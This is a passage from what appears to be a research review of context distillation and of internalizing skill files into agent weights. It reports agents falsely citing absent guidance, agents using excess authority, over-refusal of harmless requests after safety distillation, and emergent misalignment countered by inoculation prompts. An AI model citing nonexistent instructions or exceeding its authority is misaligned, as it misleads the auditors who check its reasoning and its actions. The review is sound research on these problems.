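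Askell and colleagues found that distillation worked better than training a model on the text of the conversations. None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, but models prompted with them often avoided causing harm. Distillation can pass on this effect because the student learns from how the teacher behaves when prompted with the conversations, rather than from their text.

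Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, let the teacher reason in a scratchpad before answering. They then deleted the instructions and the scratchpad, and trained the student to give the final answer from the task alone. They could also repeat the process with new instructions to overwrite old ones.

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta used context distillation to make its Llama 2-Chat assistant safer. The developers put a cue such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before requests designed to provoke unsafe answers, then trained the model on its safer answers without the cue. Sometimes this made a good answer worse, because the model overemphasised the cue and raised vague, generic concerns. With harmless requests, it led to more refusals. The developers therefore used distillation only for the provocative requests,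 and kept a distilled answer only if a separate scoring model scored it higher than the original.

Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* that all the evaluations in Meta's report still used a safety prompt. Without scores for the model without the prompt, we can't calculate how much of the cue's effect ended up in the weights. They also describe later experiments in which this prompt made the model safer, so the training had not made the cue redundant.

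### Stopping the training early

In *Prompt Baking*, Bhargava, Witkowski and colleagues (2024) trained a small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter, so that the model without the cue matched the output probabilities of the model with the cue. This often took as little as five minutes. When the cue told the model to always be sad, the negativity of its answers without the cue rose smoothly during training, from the usual level to the level with the cue.

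Stopping training early produced what they call a "half-baked" model, which consistently wrote moderately sad answers rather than switching between neutral and very sad ones. A residue of 0.5 is an average and could describe either pattern, so an experimenter has to look at the individual answers. In this report's own comparison, the procedure is a little like fading in reverse, since the cue is absent throughout and the behaviour gets stronger in steps.

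Partial training was less reliable for facts. In preliminary tests, half-baked facts sometimes caused a model to make up related information. Full training worked better. Bhargava and colleagues trained a model on two news headlines about Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging app Telegram, and asked it 20 questions about them. It answered 5% correctly without the headlines or training, 80% with both headlines in its context, and 77.5% after training on both, which gives a residue of (77.5 − 5) / (80 − 5), or 0.97. For the first headline alone, it scored 65% with the headline in context and 55% after training, a residue of 0.83.

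The trained models still responded to the original cue, and adding it back often produced a stronger effect than it had originally. Trained-in personas also stayed nearly constant over long conversations, while prompted personas weakened. This would be expected if a prompt's influence weakens with distance, since a trained-in persona doesn't depend on a prompt.

In one sample answer, a model trained on a headline about a typhoon in Japan advised a user there to take an umbrella "according to current weather reports". The advice shows that the model could apply the fact to a new question, but the model attributed the fact to weather reports when it had none in its context.

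### Citing guidance that is no longer there

Two years later, in *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens when developers move a skill file into a model's weights, a process called internalization. They trained agents based on Qwen3.5-4B and the larger Qwen3.5-9B to do household chores in a simulated home, shop online and solve grid puzzles from the ARC-AGI-1 test. Each model first attempted training tasks with a skill file that described useful procedures. The experimenters kept the successful runs, deleted the skill file from them and trained the model on its own reasoning and actions.

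In one puzzle, the agent planned to check its solution with a script called solve.py. With the skill in its context, it wrote, "According to the task guidance, I need to create it." Training on such runs taught the habit of writing a script, but also of citing the guidance. In a later test with no skill, a trained agent sensibly decided to create the script, but cited guidance it had not been given: "Let me create the solve.py file as described in the guidance."

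Trained agents cited absent guidance in 12.2–46.0% of test runs, compared with 0–1.5% for the untrained models.

| Model and task | Training runs that cited the skill | Test runs citing absent guidance | Explicit claims only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, chores | 34.0% | 16.1% | 4.0% |
| 4B, shopping | 64.8% | 46.0% | 16.8% |
| 4B, puzzles | 43.9% | 15.8% | 13.5% |
| 9B, chores | 40.3% | 33.9% | 5.1% |
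| 9B, shopping | 18.3% | 12.2% | 2.8% |
| 9B, puzzles | 75.4% | 37.3% | 34.8% |

The last column leaves out runs in which an agent only mentioned the name of a strategy from the deleted skill, such as "Destination First Policy". A reader might think the agent had invented the name. Leaving out these runs lowers the range to 2.8–34.8% and removes most of the problem in the chores, but almost none of it in the puzzles.

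The simplest explanation is that training rewards every word of a successful run equally, so when it moves control of the useful action from the skill to the task, it also moves control of the phrase "according to the guidance". Similarly, a child whose teacher gives the cue "say dog" might learn to answer "say dog" when shown a picture of a dog. This comparison is the report's own. Snell, Klein and Zhong would have avoided most such phrases by deleting the scratchpad, but an agent that works in many steps may need to learn the reasoning too.

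The false citations rarely affect whether the agent completes the task, but they matter because people use an agent's stated reasons to check its work. Someone auditing the solve.py run could waste time looking for instructions that don't exist. Liu and colleagues also suggest that an agent might follow absent rules it recalls even when they conflict with its visible instructions, though the team did not test this.

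Telling the teacher not to mention the skill made it more likely to refer to text that would later be deleted. On 1,000 household tasks, the share of runs with such references rose from 38.9% to 51.9%. Some agents had started citing the ban itself, which the experimenters deleted along with the skill. A different mix of solved tasks can't explain the rise, because the agents' success rate hardly changed and the references also increased on the 465 tasks that agents solved under both prompts.

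Further reinforcement learning didn't eliminate the false citations either. After 60 rounds of training on chores or shopping tasks, agents still produced them at 69–86% of the earlier rate. The reward depended only on completing the task, so an agent gained nothing by dropping a phrase that didn't interfere with it.

### Finding the sentences and masking them

Liu and colleagues built a detector to find these sentences in the training runs. It uses two kinds of evidence.

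The first is how much the skill changes a sentence's likelihood. For each token, a frozen copy of the original model calculates the probability with the skill in its context and again without it:

Δ = log p(token | skill, earlier text) − log p(token | earlier text)

If the word "guidance" had a probability of 0.2 with the skill and 0.002 without it, Δ would be log 100, or about 4.6. For a word the skill doesn't affect, Δ is zero. The detector uses the average Δ over the sentence and the highest average over any four consecutive tokens. The four-token average can detect a short phrase such as "according to the skill" inside a long sentence.

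A good skill also raises the probability of good plans, so the detector can't rely on likelihood alone. For example, a plan to look inside a container may have a high Δ even if the agent doesn't cite the skill as its source. The detector also uses the model's hidden states, averaged over the sentence, because they contain information about the sentence's meaning. A simple classifier combines the two kinds of evidence into a score. The experimenters trained the classifier on labels from another model, Kimi-K2.7-Code, which judged whether each sentence cited a source that was visible only with the skill.

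Likelihood and hidden states both helped the detector, but hidden states helped more. In the 4B model's puzzle runs, likelihood alone caught 91% of the false citations, but more than 95% of the sentences it flagged were false positives. Hidden states alone worked almost as well as the full detector. Searching for words such as "guide" and "strategy" was useless in the shopping runs because the agents often used those words in ordinary sentences.

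The experimenters then masked the flagged sentences. These stayed in the text, so later steps in a run could still build on them, but the student was not trained to write them. In the 4B runs, the masked sentences made up only 0.08–1.21% of the tokens that the student would otherwise have been trained to produce.

Masking reduced false citations by 72.5–94.6% across six settings and did not significantly change success in any of them. On the shopping tasks, the 4B agent's false-citation rate fell from 46.0% to 3.4%. Masking the same number of randomly chosen sentences gave a rate of 49.4%, so the improvement depended on which sentences were masked. Giving the flagged sentences less weight, rather than none, lowered the rate only to 28.4%. Masking worked least well for the 9B agent on the puzzles, where the detector missed about 30% of the sentences it should have flagged and the rate after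 masking was 10.3%.

The counts look reliable. Kimi did both the original labelling and the final audit, but human reviewers agreed with it on 255 of 260 citations it had flagged. GPT-6.1 Sol rechecked 1,245 runs that Kimi had passed and found only five with a false citation. However, the experimenters trained each version only once, so small differences between versions could be due to chance.

Success hardly changed, so the learned behaviour clearly doesn't depend on the agent mentioning the skill. Masking also removes a clue to the behaviour's origin, because an investigator who searched the agent's output for references to missing instructions would find far fewer, even though the skill's effect was still in the weights.

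### Vocabulary from a training-time memory

A cue can leave traces in a student model's wording even if the student never copies the teacher's text. In *Procedural Memory Distillation*, Liu, Bansal and colleagues (2026) had a model answer science questions and programming problems many times during training. The software kept a memory of strategies that had worked, lessons from failures, and general patterns called behaviours. The student wrote its own answers without seeing this memory. A copy of the model that could see it served as the teacher, and training moved the student's probability for each next token towards the teacher's.

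As training went on, more of the student's answers contained the words "strategy", "lesson" and "behavior", although the student never had the memory in its context. The increase was clearest in biology, physics and materials science. The teacher's prompt used headings such as "Relevant strategies" and "Lessons from past failed attempts", so the memory is a likely source of these words.

The word counts are weak evidence by themselves, because "behavior" is an ordinary word in science and a longer answer is more likely to contain any given word. The median biology answer was 474 tokens, compared with 185 for a similar method without the stored memory. Liu, Bansal and colleagues also compared matched answers by hand. Most of the extra length came from rejecting the options one by one, justifying the line of reasoning, and using phrases that resembled named entries in the memory. This supports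 their view that the student learned a way of reasoning as well as words, but they don't say how many answers they compared.

They did not count false citations, so their results can't be compared with those for skill files. Skill-SD, a related method in which a teacher also scores the student's own answers, produced no false citations when Liu, He and colleagues tried it on the household tasks. But it relied mainly on rewards for success and gave the teacher's scores a weight of only 0.001, which may be too low for the student to learn a phrase from the teacher.

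### Deleting the skill or keeping it

Deleting the skill before training seems natural because the student will have to work without it. The alternative is to leave it in the training input and remove it only after training. Two studies from November 2026 compared these options and got opposite results.

Liu, He and colleagues found that when the skill was absent at test time, agents succeeded more often in all six settings if it had also been deleted from the training input.

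| Model and task | Untrained | Trained with skill kept | Trained with skill deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, chores | 39.4% | 76.3% | 83.9% |
| 4B, shopping | 6.8% | 35.4% | 39.2% |
| 4B, puzzles | 2.0% | 5.3% | 13.3% |
| 9B, chores | 48.2% | 74.8% | 82.8% |
| 9B, shopping | 6.6% | 43.0% | 46.8% |
| 9B, puzzles | 7.0% | 20.0% | 27.5% |

Deleting the skill beat keeping it by 3.8 to 8.0 percentage points. The difference was statistically significant for the chores and puzzles but not for the shopping. When the experimenters trained only a small adapter, the gap grew to between 11.0 and 28.8 points, mainly because keeping the skill worked much worse.

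Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMaster*, found that keeping the skill was better by 2.15 to 4.01 points, again in all six of their settings and with no skill at test time. They suggest that a visible rule helps the student learn when an action is appropriate. In one of their examples, the skill explains that a script needs permission to run directly but not if another program runs it. Without this rule, the student sees the teacher leave the permissions alone and has to infer why. This explanation is plausible, but it should also apply to household procedures, so it can't by itself explain why the two studies disagree.

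Their methods differed in several ways.

| | Liu, He and colleagues | *AutoMaster* |
|---|---|---|
| Student | Qwen3.5-4B and 9B | Qwen3.5-4B and 9B |
| Teacher | The same model as the student | DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Preview |
| Skills | Prepared in advance for each kind of task | Written by an AI agent for particular groups of tasks |
| Training runs | 497–2,281, all successful | 512, chosen by the agent |
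| Tests | Chores, shopping, grid puzzles | Command-line work, web search, building software |
| Test size | 274–500 tasks, one attempt each | 50–185 tasks, three attempts each |

Both teams used the same students and trained all the weights for three rounds at the same peak learning rate, so these choices can't explain the conflict, but the choice of teacher might. Liu, He and colleagues trained each model on text it had written itself. If the skill is still in the context, the model already gives that text a high probability, so training has little to correct. Selecting only the successful runs gives training some direction, which could be why the agents still improved. Deleting the skill makes the same text less likely, so the model has more to learn.

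Similarly, Terrace's pigeons learned little about the lines while they could still use full-strength colours to tell when to peck. In *AutoMaster*, a different model wrote the training runs. The student would have predicted that model's text poorly even with the skill in its context, so it had plenty to learn either way, and the skill could help it interpret the text.

The variety of the skills may also matter. If the same skill text accompanies every example of a kind of task, the student can come to depend on it, much as the girl with the iPad depended on her therapist's words. Developers who use inoculation prompting deliberately try to create such a dependence. The *AutoMaster* agent wrote different skills for different tasks and could also choose training runs that used no skills, so any one text would have been a less reliable cue. Both explanations are this report's own.

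The *AutoMaster* result is also the less certain of the two. Its agent could train each student for up to five rounds and saw the test scores after each round before choosing a final version. The version that kept the skills was probably this chosen one. If so, part of its lead over the version retrained once without the skills may be luck from picking the best score. The spread between repeated evaluations suggests that picking the best of five equally good versions would add about one or two points. That could explain a good part of the difference, though probably not all of it in every setting.

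False citations are unlikely to be the main cause. If they had held back the *AutoMaster* students that trained without the skills, masking them in the other study should have raised success noticeably, and it didn't. To test the explanation about teachers, an experimenter could train students on either their own runs or another model's runs of the same tasks, with the same skill kept or deleted in each case. If the explanation is right, students should do better with the skill deleted when they train on their own runs, but not when they train on the other model's.

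### A security prompt that stayed in training

Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained an agent with its instructions and then tested it without some of them. They wanted the agent to use no more authority than a task required, a principle called least privilege. For example, an agent asked to read a bug report and suggest a fix should not edit any files.

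Tu and Tu trained Qwen3.5-4B on 1,500 tasks with reinforcement learning. The reward was higher for completing a task with proper evidence and lower for using unnecessary authority. Throughout training, the agent had a long prompt containing a description of the software and a reminder about least privilege. They then ran 1,648 test episodes with each of three prompts. They counted an episode as a safe success if the agent completed the task properly without exceeding its authority.

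| Prompt at test time | Safe success, untrained | Safe success, trained | Excess authority, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 61.65% | 97.63% | 0.73% |
| Security wording removed | 60.92% | 97.63% | 0.97% |
| One line only | 57.95% | 97.39% | 1.46% |

Removing the security wording did not change the trained agent's rate of safe success. Episodes with excess authority rose slightly, from about 12 to 16, and to 24 with the one-line prompt. The one-line prompt also left out useful information about the software, so the change from 12 to 16 is the better measure of the security wording's effect.

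The agent therefore did not depend on the wording, even though the wording was there throughout training. The rewards taught the behaviour directly. The wording had almost no effect that could move into the weights, since it had raised the untrained model's safe success by only 0.73 points, and a residue calculated from so small a difference would mean very little. Tu and Tu also ran the training three times and tested the prompts only on the best of the three agents, which had 97.63% safe success on these tasks, compared with about 86% for the other two.

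The prompt's wording mattered more in an unfamiliar setting. ToolPrivBench tests whether an agent chooses a more powerful tool when a weaker one would do, for instance after the weaker one fails temporarily. With the test's default prompt, the untrained model chose a needlessly powerful tool in 45.2% of cases and the trained agent in 45.0%. When the prompt asked for restraint, the rates fell to 41.2% and 37.9%. Training made no visible difference under the default prompt, but it made the agent respond more strongly to a related cue.

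Tu and Tu then trained the agent on another 400 tasks, half of them in the style of ToolPrivBench. Its rate of excessive choices fell to 38.1% with the default prompt and 26.7% with the request for restraint. The training made the agent more restrained even without the request, but the request still helped.

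## Withdrawing skill files in stages: SKILL0

Tu and Tu's agent had the same prompt throughout training. In *SKILL0*, Lu, Yao and colleagues (2026) began with several skill files in an agent's context and removed them in stages, so that the agent did the last part of its training without any. This is the closest counterpart to fading among methods for training language models, though the comparison is this report's own. Lu and colleagues compare their method with the way people first follow instructions and later act from memory.

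They used reinforcement learning. The agent attempted each task several times, and training strengthened the actions in the higher-scoring attempts.

### Testing and removing the files

Most of the experiments used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, with six files of advice from earlier work. The advice in the heating file, for example, is to pick up exactly the object named in the task, open the microwave, put the object inside and heat it. A general file includes the advice to search every likely place once before going back to any of them.

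Training ran for up to 180 steps in three equal stages. The limit on the number of files in stage s was

limit(s) = N × (S − s) / (S − 1), rounded up

where N is the number of files and S is the number of stages. With six files and three stages, the limits are 6, 3 and 0.

In the first two stages, the software reviewed the files every ten steps.

1. The agent attempted a set of validation tasks related to each file, with skills in its context and again without them. The file's helpfulness was the success rate with skills minus the success rate without.
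2. The software dropped any file whose helpfulness was zero or negative.
3. It ranked the remaining files by helpfulness and kept the best ones, up to the limit.

In an invented example, the agent completes 70% of heating tasks with skills and 50% without, so the heating file's helpfulness is 20 points. It completes 90% of cleaning tasks with skills and 88% without, so the cleaning file's helpfulness is 2 points. If four files still help when the limit falls to three, the cleaning file may have to go, although it is still slightly useful. In the last stage, every file goes, however helpful it is. Helpfulness determines the order in which files leave, but the schedule sets the point by which all of them must be gone. Lu and colleagues are therefore not quite right to say that their method withdraws a skill only when the agent no longer benefits from it.

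The validation attempts without skills are probe trials. Unlike a teacher's probes, they can't teach the task by accident, because they don't change the model's weights.

The probes are noisy, though. Lu and colleagues used 1,000 validation tasks. If these were divided evenly among six files, each success rate would come from about 167 tasks. With success rates near 80%, the difference between two of them would have a standard error of about 4 points, so a file that truly added 4 points would look useless or harmful in nearly one test out of five.

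The paper is also unclear about what the test compares. The main text describes comparing success with and without one file. The published algorithm compares all the files still in use with none, and an appendix compares all of them with all but one. The difference matters because the algorithm's version could keep a useless heating file if the general file helped with heating.

### Results without the skills

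After this training, a 3-billion-weight agent based on Qwen2.5-VL-3B completed 87.9% of ALFWorld tasks without skill files. AgentOCR, a similar method that never used skill files, reached 78.2% with the same model. With a 7-billion-weight model, the scores were 89.8% and 81.2%. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the smaller agent bought the right product in 66.4% of tasks, compared with 56.3% for AgentOCR.

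The gains on questions that required a search engine are less convincing. The smaller model averaged 40.8% over seven sets of questions, compared with 34.2% for AgentOCR. But about 87% of this gain came from one set, Bamboogle, where the model scored 63.7%, compared with 24.0% for AgentOCR. For the larger model, all of the gain came from Bamboogle.

The helpfulness of the ALFWorld files rose during training and then fell towards zero. Lu and colleagues explain that the agent could make little use of the advice at first, then learned to follow it, and finally learned to act without it. The untrained model's results support the first part, since skills raised its success rate only from 17.6% to 23.8%. The later fall is as expected if control transferred, because success without skills caught up while success with them stayed high. The fall alone would not show this, since helpfulness would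 also have reached zero if both rates had collapsed.

### When the skills stay throughout training

Lu and colleagues tried other schedules on ALFWorld with the smaller model and tested each agent with and without skills.

| Files allowed in each stage | Success with skills | Success without | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 3, 0 | 86.3% | 87.9% | +1.6 |
| 6, 6, 6 | 85.9% | 72.6% | −13.3 |
| 6, 4, 2, 1, 0 | 70.3% | 71.1% | +0.8 |
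| 0, 0, 0 | not tested | 78.9% | |
| 6, 3, 0, keeping unhelpful files | 81.6% | 78.9% | −2.7 |
| 6, 3, 0, choosing files at random | 76.6% | 62.9% | −13.7 |

In another version, which kept all the files and never tested their helpfulness, success fell by 12.3 points when the skills were removed.

With the agent that never had skills as the baseline, the residue for the 6, 3, 0 schedule is (87.9 − 78.9) / (86.3 − 78.9), or about 1.2, so the skills' whole benefit survived their removal. For 6, 6, 6 it is (72.6 − 78.9) / (85.9 − 78.9), or −0.9. The agent trained with skills throughout did worse without them than the agent that never had them, which clearly shows both prompt dependence and negative transfer.

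The dependence was limited to certain tasks. When the 6, 6, 6 agent lost its skill files, its success rate fell from 95.2% to 25.8% on heating and from 74.1% to 36.7% on cooling. It did slightly better without them on cleaning and on tasks with two objects. The agent trained without skill files completed 83.2% of the cooling tasks, so cooling doesn't require the file, but the 6, 6, 6 agent had apparently learned to rely on it.

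### Gradual withdrawal or practice without the files

These results show that an agent can become dependent on skills that stay in place throughout training, but not that withdrawal has to be gradual. No schedule in the paper or its appendices goes from six files to none in one step during training. The 6, 6, 6 agent lost all its files at once, but only after training, when it could no longer adapt.

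The 6, 3, 0 agent could practise without files for up to 60 steps in its final stage. This practice could explain why it no longer needed them, whether or not the stage with three files helped. A 6, 6, 0 schedule would test this by keeping the same final practice but removing all six files at once. If that agent also reached about 88%, gradual withdrawal would have contributed little.

In the one test of smaller steps, removing files more gradually gave a worse result. The 6, 4, 2, 1, 0 agent never lost more than two files at a time, yet it finished 16.8 points below the 6, 3, 0 agent and 7.8 points below the one that never had skills. *SKILL0* argues in an appendix that training is more stable when each stage removes fewer files, which would favour the longer schedule. But five equal stages leave only 36 steps for practice without files, compared with 60 for three stages. The agent on the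 longer schedule also scored poorly with skills, so its problem was not dependence on them.

The result for random selection is even harder to explain. If that agent followed the published algorithm, it could receive all the helpful files in the first stage and received none in the last, just like the standard agent. The two differed only in which files they had in the middle stage, which seems too little to explain a gap of 25 points in success without skills. Lu and colleagues give one figure for each version and no spread between repeated runs, so chance may have produced much of the gap. The same caution applies to the longer schedule and, to a lesser degree, to the 6, 6, 6 agent. The finding of dependence is safer because the version without helpfulness tests showed a similar drop.

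SKILL0 also differs from Terrace's fading in that it removes whole files, whereas Terrace gradually weakened a single cue. An agent that has to heat a potato has the complete heating file until the software deletes it, so the withdrawal is fairly abrupt for that task. A procedure closer to fading would shorten each file in stages, perhaps from full instructions to a list of headings and then to a single phrase.

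### Direct tests of gradual withdrawal

Other experiments compare gradual and abrupt withdrawal more directly than SKILL0 does. *Tool-to-Self* (2026) trains a model to predict what visual tools would have shown, so that it can work without them. Gradually reducing access to the tools gave an "internalization rate" of 0.42, while cutting it off abruptly gave 0.27. Penalizing the model for each tool call instead of withdrawing the tools gave only 0.13.

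*Training Trajectories Determine Circuit Removability in Annealable Soft-Prior Transformers* (2026) reports the test most like Terrace's. The aid was a bias built into the network, which the experimenters could turn down smoothly. On a task that involved finding an earlier item in a sequence, smooth fades worked, but removing the aid in two steps did not, and abrupt removal did much worse than smooth fades. On a related task, networks kept 83–97% accuracy with the aid off after a smooth fade, depending on how often the patterns repeated.

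The advantage of fading nearly disappeared when the networks had to work out a numerical relationship from examples. Their error was 0.065 after fading and 0.072 when trained without the aid. Networks that had the aid but were under no pressure to give it up had an error of 0.130 once it was turned off. The paper concludes that fading helps most on tasks where training without the aid fails. Terrace's procedure had a similar purpose, since it produced a discrimination that his birds otherwise learned only with errors.

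*Teach to Learn* (2026) found that removing hints too quickly weakened useful early feedback, while removing them too slowly prolonged the mismatch between training with hints and working without them. A schedule that responded to the model's progress did better than two schedules fixed in advance. *Scaf-GRPO* (2025) lets the model try problems alone before giving it any hints. Giving hints from the start lowered performance by a relative 9.2%, which the paper attributes to dependence on them. The hints start general and become more specific only if the model still fails, so the method resembles least-to-most prompting.

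*Harness Annealing* (2026) applies withdrawal to the software that guides an agent's work. After training with less of this support, a model with 9 billion weights improved from 72.0 to 77.0 on questions about software, tested with the least support. Practice from the extra training could explain part of the gain. *AutoScaffold* (2026) adapts its support as the model learns and improves results without support in four domains, but leaves for future work when such support improves a model's independent ability.

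### Giving more credit for success without skills

Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLC*, object to two features of SKILL0. Its schedule is fixed before training, so it may remove the files before or after the agent is ready. Also, at any point in training, all attempts at a task have the same skills in context, so the training can't distinguish a success that depended on the skills from one that didn't.

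Their method, SKILLC, has the agent attempt the same task with and without the skill in the same training step. If the skill helps, successes without it receive extra credit. The credit for each attempt is roughly

credit = overall score + 0.4 × (score within its own group ± C)

The overall score compares an attempt with all the attempts in the step, and the second score compares it only with others that had the same access to the skill. C grows with the skill's measured advantage. The software adds C for attempts made without the skill and subtracts C for attempts made with it.

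In an invented example, the agent succeeds in three of four attempts with the skill and one of four without it. The advantage is 0.75 − 0.25, so C is about 0.5. A success with the skill is 0.58 standard deviations above its group's average, while a success without it is 1.73 above. If every success has an overall score of 1, the credit is 1 + 0.4 × (0.58 − 0.5), or about 1.0, with the skill and 1 + 0.4 × (1.73 + 0.5), or about 1.9, without it. The training therefore strengthens the unaided success almost twice as much. As the advantage shrinks, C also shrinks, and the agent makes fewer of its attempts with the skill.

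Differential reinforcement, one of the treatments for the girl with the iPad, followed a similar principle. This comparison is the report's own.

On ALFWorld without skills, SKILLC reached 90.6% and SKILL0 reached 85.9%, each averaged over five runs with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On WebShop, they reached 74.0% and 70.9%. Without the paired attempts, SKILLC's ALFWorld score fell to 87.3%, the largest loss from removing any one part of the method. SKILLC did 33.4 points better than SKILL0 on tasks with two objects, but 11.5 points worse on simple pick-and-place tasks, where the skill gave little advantage to measure.

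The comparison may also have been unfair to SKILL0. According to Lin and colleagues, their version still had four files at step 100 and two at step 150, when the original schedule would allow at most three and then none. SKILL0 was therefore trained for less time without skills than its designers intended. SKILLC also has a fixed schedule, with limits of 6, 3 and 0 files applied in addition to its measurements.

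GiGPO, a form of reinforcement learning that gives credit for individual steps and never uses skills, is a bigger challenge to both methods. In Lin and colleagues' results table, it scored 90.8% on ALFWorld, slightly above SKILLC, and 72.8% on WebShop, slightly below.

### Training on the useful actions

*SIRI* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) also starts from GiGPO. The agent first trains without skills. It then writes skills based on its successful attempts, and the software keeps those that improve results in paired attempts with and without them. In the last phase, the agent learns to reproduce helpful actions from the attempts with skills after the skill text has been deleted.

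| WebShop agent | Success |
|---|---|
| Never had skills (GiGPO) | 72.8% |
| Before the last phase, with skills | 80.5% |
| Before the last phase, without skills | 71.9% |
| After the last phase, without skills | 81.3% |

Before the last phase, the residue was (71.9 − 72.8) / (80.5 − 72.8), or about −0.1. Almost none of the benefit remained when the skills were removed, even though the agent had made some of its attempts without them throughout the second phase. After the last phase, the residue was 1.1. Practising both with and without a cue may therefore not be enough for transfer. SIRI's extra step trains the transfer directly.

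The last phase uses only the agent's actions, not its reasoning, so it should avoid teaching the agent to cite guidance that is no longer there. He and colleagues did not test for such citations.

### Deleting the skill in one step

Liu, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *SkillCore*, withdrew skills in a single step. They started with about 3.35 million records of agents doing real work for users. Only 3.2% of these showed an agent successfully loading a skill and then acting. From a selection of those records, they deleted the skill text and the agent's request for it but kept the later actions, producing about 10,000 edited records. They trained models on the edited records and trained a control group on the same records with the skill text left in.

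In the test, each model continued a task from the point where the original agent had asked for a skill that would be useful in many tasks, but the skill was not in the context. Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether the trained model's continuation was better than the untrained model's.

| Model and training | Asked for the skill | Judged better than untrained | Asked for specialised skills |
|---|---|---|---|
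| 8B, untrained | 16.7% | | 50.0% |
| 8B, skill text kept | 44.5% | 58.9% | not reported |
| 8B, skill text deleted | 2.6% | 82.8% | 13.2% |
| 8B, deleted, plus records with specialised skills | 19.5% | 75.9% | 52.6% |
| 72B, untrained | 33.6% | | 65.4% |
| 72B, skill text kept | 59.5% | 35.1% | not reported |
| 72B, skill text deleted | 0.9% | 62.4% | 7.0% |
| 72B, deleted, plus records with specialised skills | 30.2% | 54.9% | 65.8% |

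Training with the text in place made the models more likely to ask for the cue and made the larger model's work worse. Deleting the text in one step nearly eliminated the requests and improved the work. At least in this kind of training, a model doesn't need gradual withdrawal to learn to act without the skill.

The last column shows a side effect of training only on edited records. The models also stopped asking for most skills that contain information they can't supply themselves, such as instructions for a private system. They seem to have learned a general habit of not asking for skills. Adding some unedited records with specialised skills restored those requests but also brought back many of the unnecessary ones.

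It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from particular skills. The smaller model's continuations also won 82.2% of comparisons for skills absent from its training, so it may have learned better working habits in general. Because the test replayed recorded results instead of carrying out the models' actions, a higher score doesn't guarantee a finished task.

### Training time

In November 2026, Liu, He and colleagues compared several methods on ALFWorld with Qwen3.5-4B. All the scores are for tests without skills.

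| Method | Success | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.4% | |
| SKILL0 | 81.0% | 19.1 hours |
| Supervised training, skill deleted | 83.9% | 1.26 hours |
| The same, with references to the skill masked | 85.0% | 1.25 hours |
| Reinforcement learning, no skills at any point | 92.0% | 5.65 hours |
| Supervised training with masking, then reinforcement learning | 96.4% | 5.93 hours |

Supervised training slightly outperformed SKILL0 in about a fifteenth of the time. The times exclude collecting and processing the successful runs that supervised training needs. On the shopping tasks, collecting runs took 9.8 GPU-hours, or a little over an hour on eight GPUs. If a similar amount were included here, supervised training would still be faster, but by a smaller margin. The masked version also needs a detector, which takes time to build, but deleting the skill scored within about a point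 of the masked version.

SKILL0 scored 11 points lower than reinforcement learning without skills, despite having 180 training updates to the other method's 60. The extra updates explain most of the extra time, since each update took about 6.4 minutes with SKILL0 and 5.7 without skills. Liu, He and colleagues adapted SKILL0 to their own software and trained each method once, so the ranking could change with better settings or another run. Still, their result is the opposite of Lu and colleagues', in which the agent with staged skills scored 9 points higher than the agent without them.

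The models' different success rates before training may explain the conflict. Qwen3.5-4B already completed 39.4% of the tasks, so reinforcement learning had many successes to strengthen without help from skills. The model in the original SKILL0 experiments completed only 17.6%, and skills may have helped it find successful actions it would otherwise have missed. This is the report's own explanation. It fits the finding that fading a built-in aid helps most when training without the aid fails.

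Skills were much more valuable in supervised training. Liu, He and colleagues trained models on 773 successful runs made either with or without the skill. Models trained on runs made without it reached 54.7%, while those trained on runs made with the skill, which was then removed from the runs, reached 82.5%. Both sets contained only successes, so the skill must have improved how the agent worked and not just how often it succeeded. A model trained by reinforcement learning can find such improvements by trial and error if it succeeds often enough to begin with, but one trained by supervised learning can only copy the runs it is given.

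## When the behaviour disappears with the cue but can be brought back: inoculation prompting

Most of the training methods described so far are meant to preserve a behaviour after its cue is withdrawn, but inoculation prompting is meant to make an unwanted behaviour disappear with the cue. A developer whose training data contain the behaviour trains the model with an instruction to produce it, then removes the instruction.

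### Training on capitals under an instruction to capitalize

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) begins with a harmless case. The experimenters took short maths questions and rewrote the answers in Spanish and in capital letters. After training on these answers, GPT-4.1 also answered unrelated questions in capitalized Spanish. To keep the Spanish and lose the capitals, the experimenters put "You always capitalize your responses" before every training example and changed nothing else. When tested without that instruction, the trained model answered unrelated questions in Spanish, with almost no capitals.

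The reverse also worked. After training with "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English and still often used capitals, although this training included no capitalized English.

In practice, inoculation prompting is aimed at emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, also behaves badly in unrelated conversations. Tan and colleagues produced emergent misalignment with three datasets: insecure code, answers that exploited a scoring rule, and unpopular tastes in art and music. Training with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced it in all three cases. The models still wrote insecure code without the instruction, so they had learned the narrow behaviour mostly without the broader misalignment.

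Other teams have also found large effects. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, strong instructions cut misaligned answers from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in three models. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) cite a 75–90% reduction in misalignment when Anthropic used the technique in reinforcement learning, and note that the company has begun using it to train Claude.

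### Why the instruction weakens the training

Tan and colleagues propose that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, so training does less to change the model's default behaviour. For example, a model might write in capitals with probability 0.001 by default and 0.9 when told to. If capitals and ordinary text are the only options, each capitalized example pushes the model towards capitals with a strength of one minus the probability it already assigns to them, which is 0.999 without the instruction and 0.1 with it.

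*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) expresses the same idea in terms of reward. It measures how much of an answer the instruction accounts for:

A = log p(answer | instruction, question) − log p(answer | question)

Training on an answer acts like a reward for giving it. Adding the instruction lowers that reward by β × A, where β is a constant of the training method. In the invented example, if the data make capitals almost certain, the reward is about 6.9β without the instruction. A is log 900, or about 6.8, so adding the instruction lowers the reward to about 0.1β. A has the same form as the Δ that Liu, He and colleagues used to find sentences that depended on a skill file.

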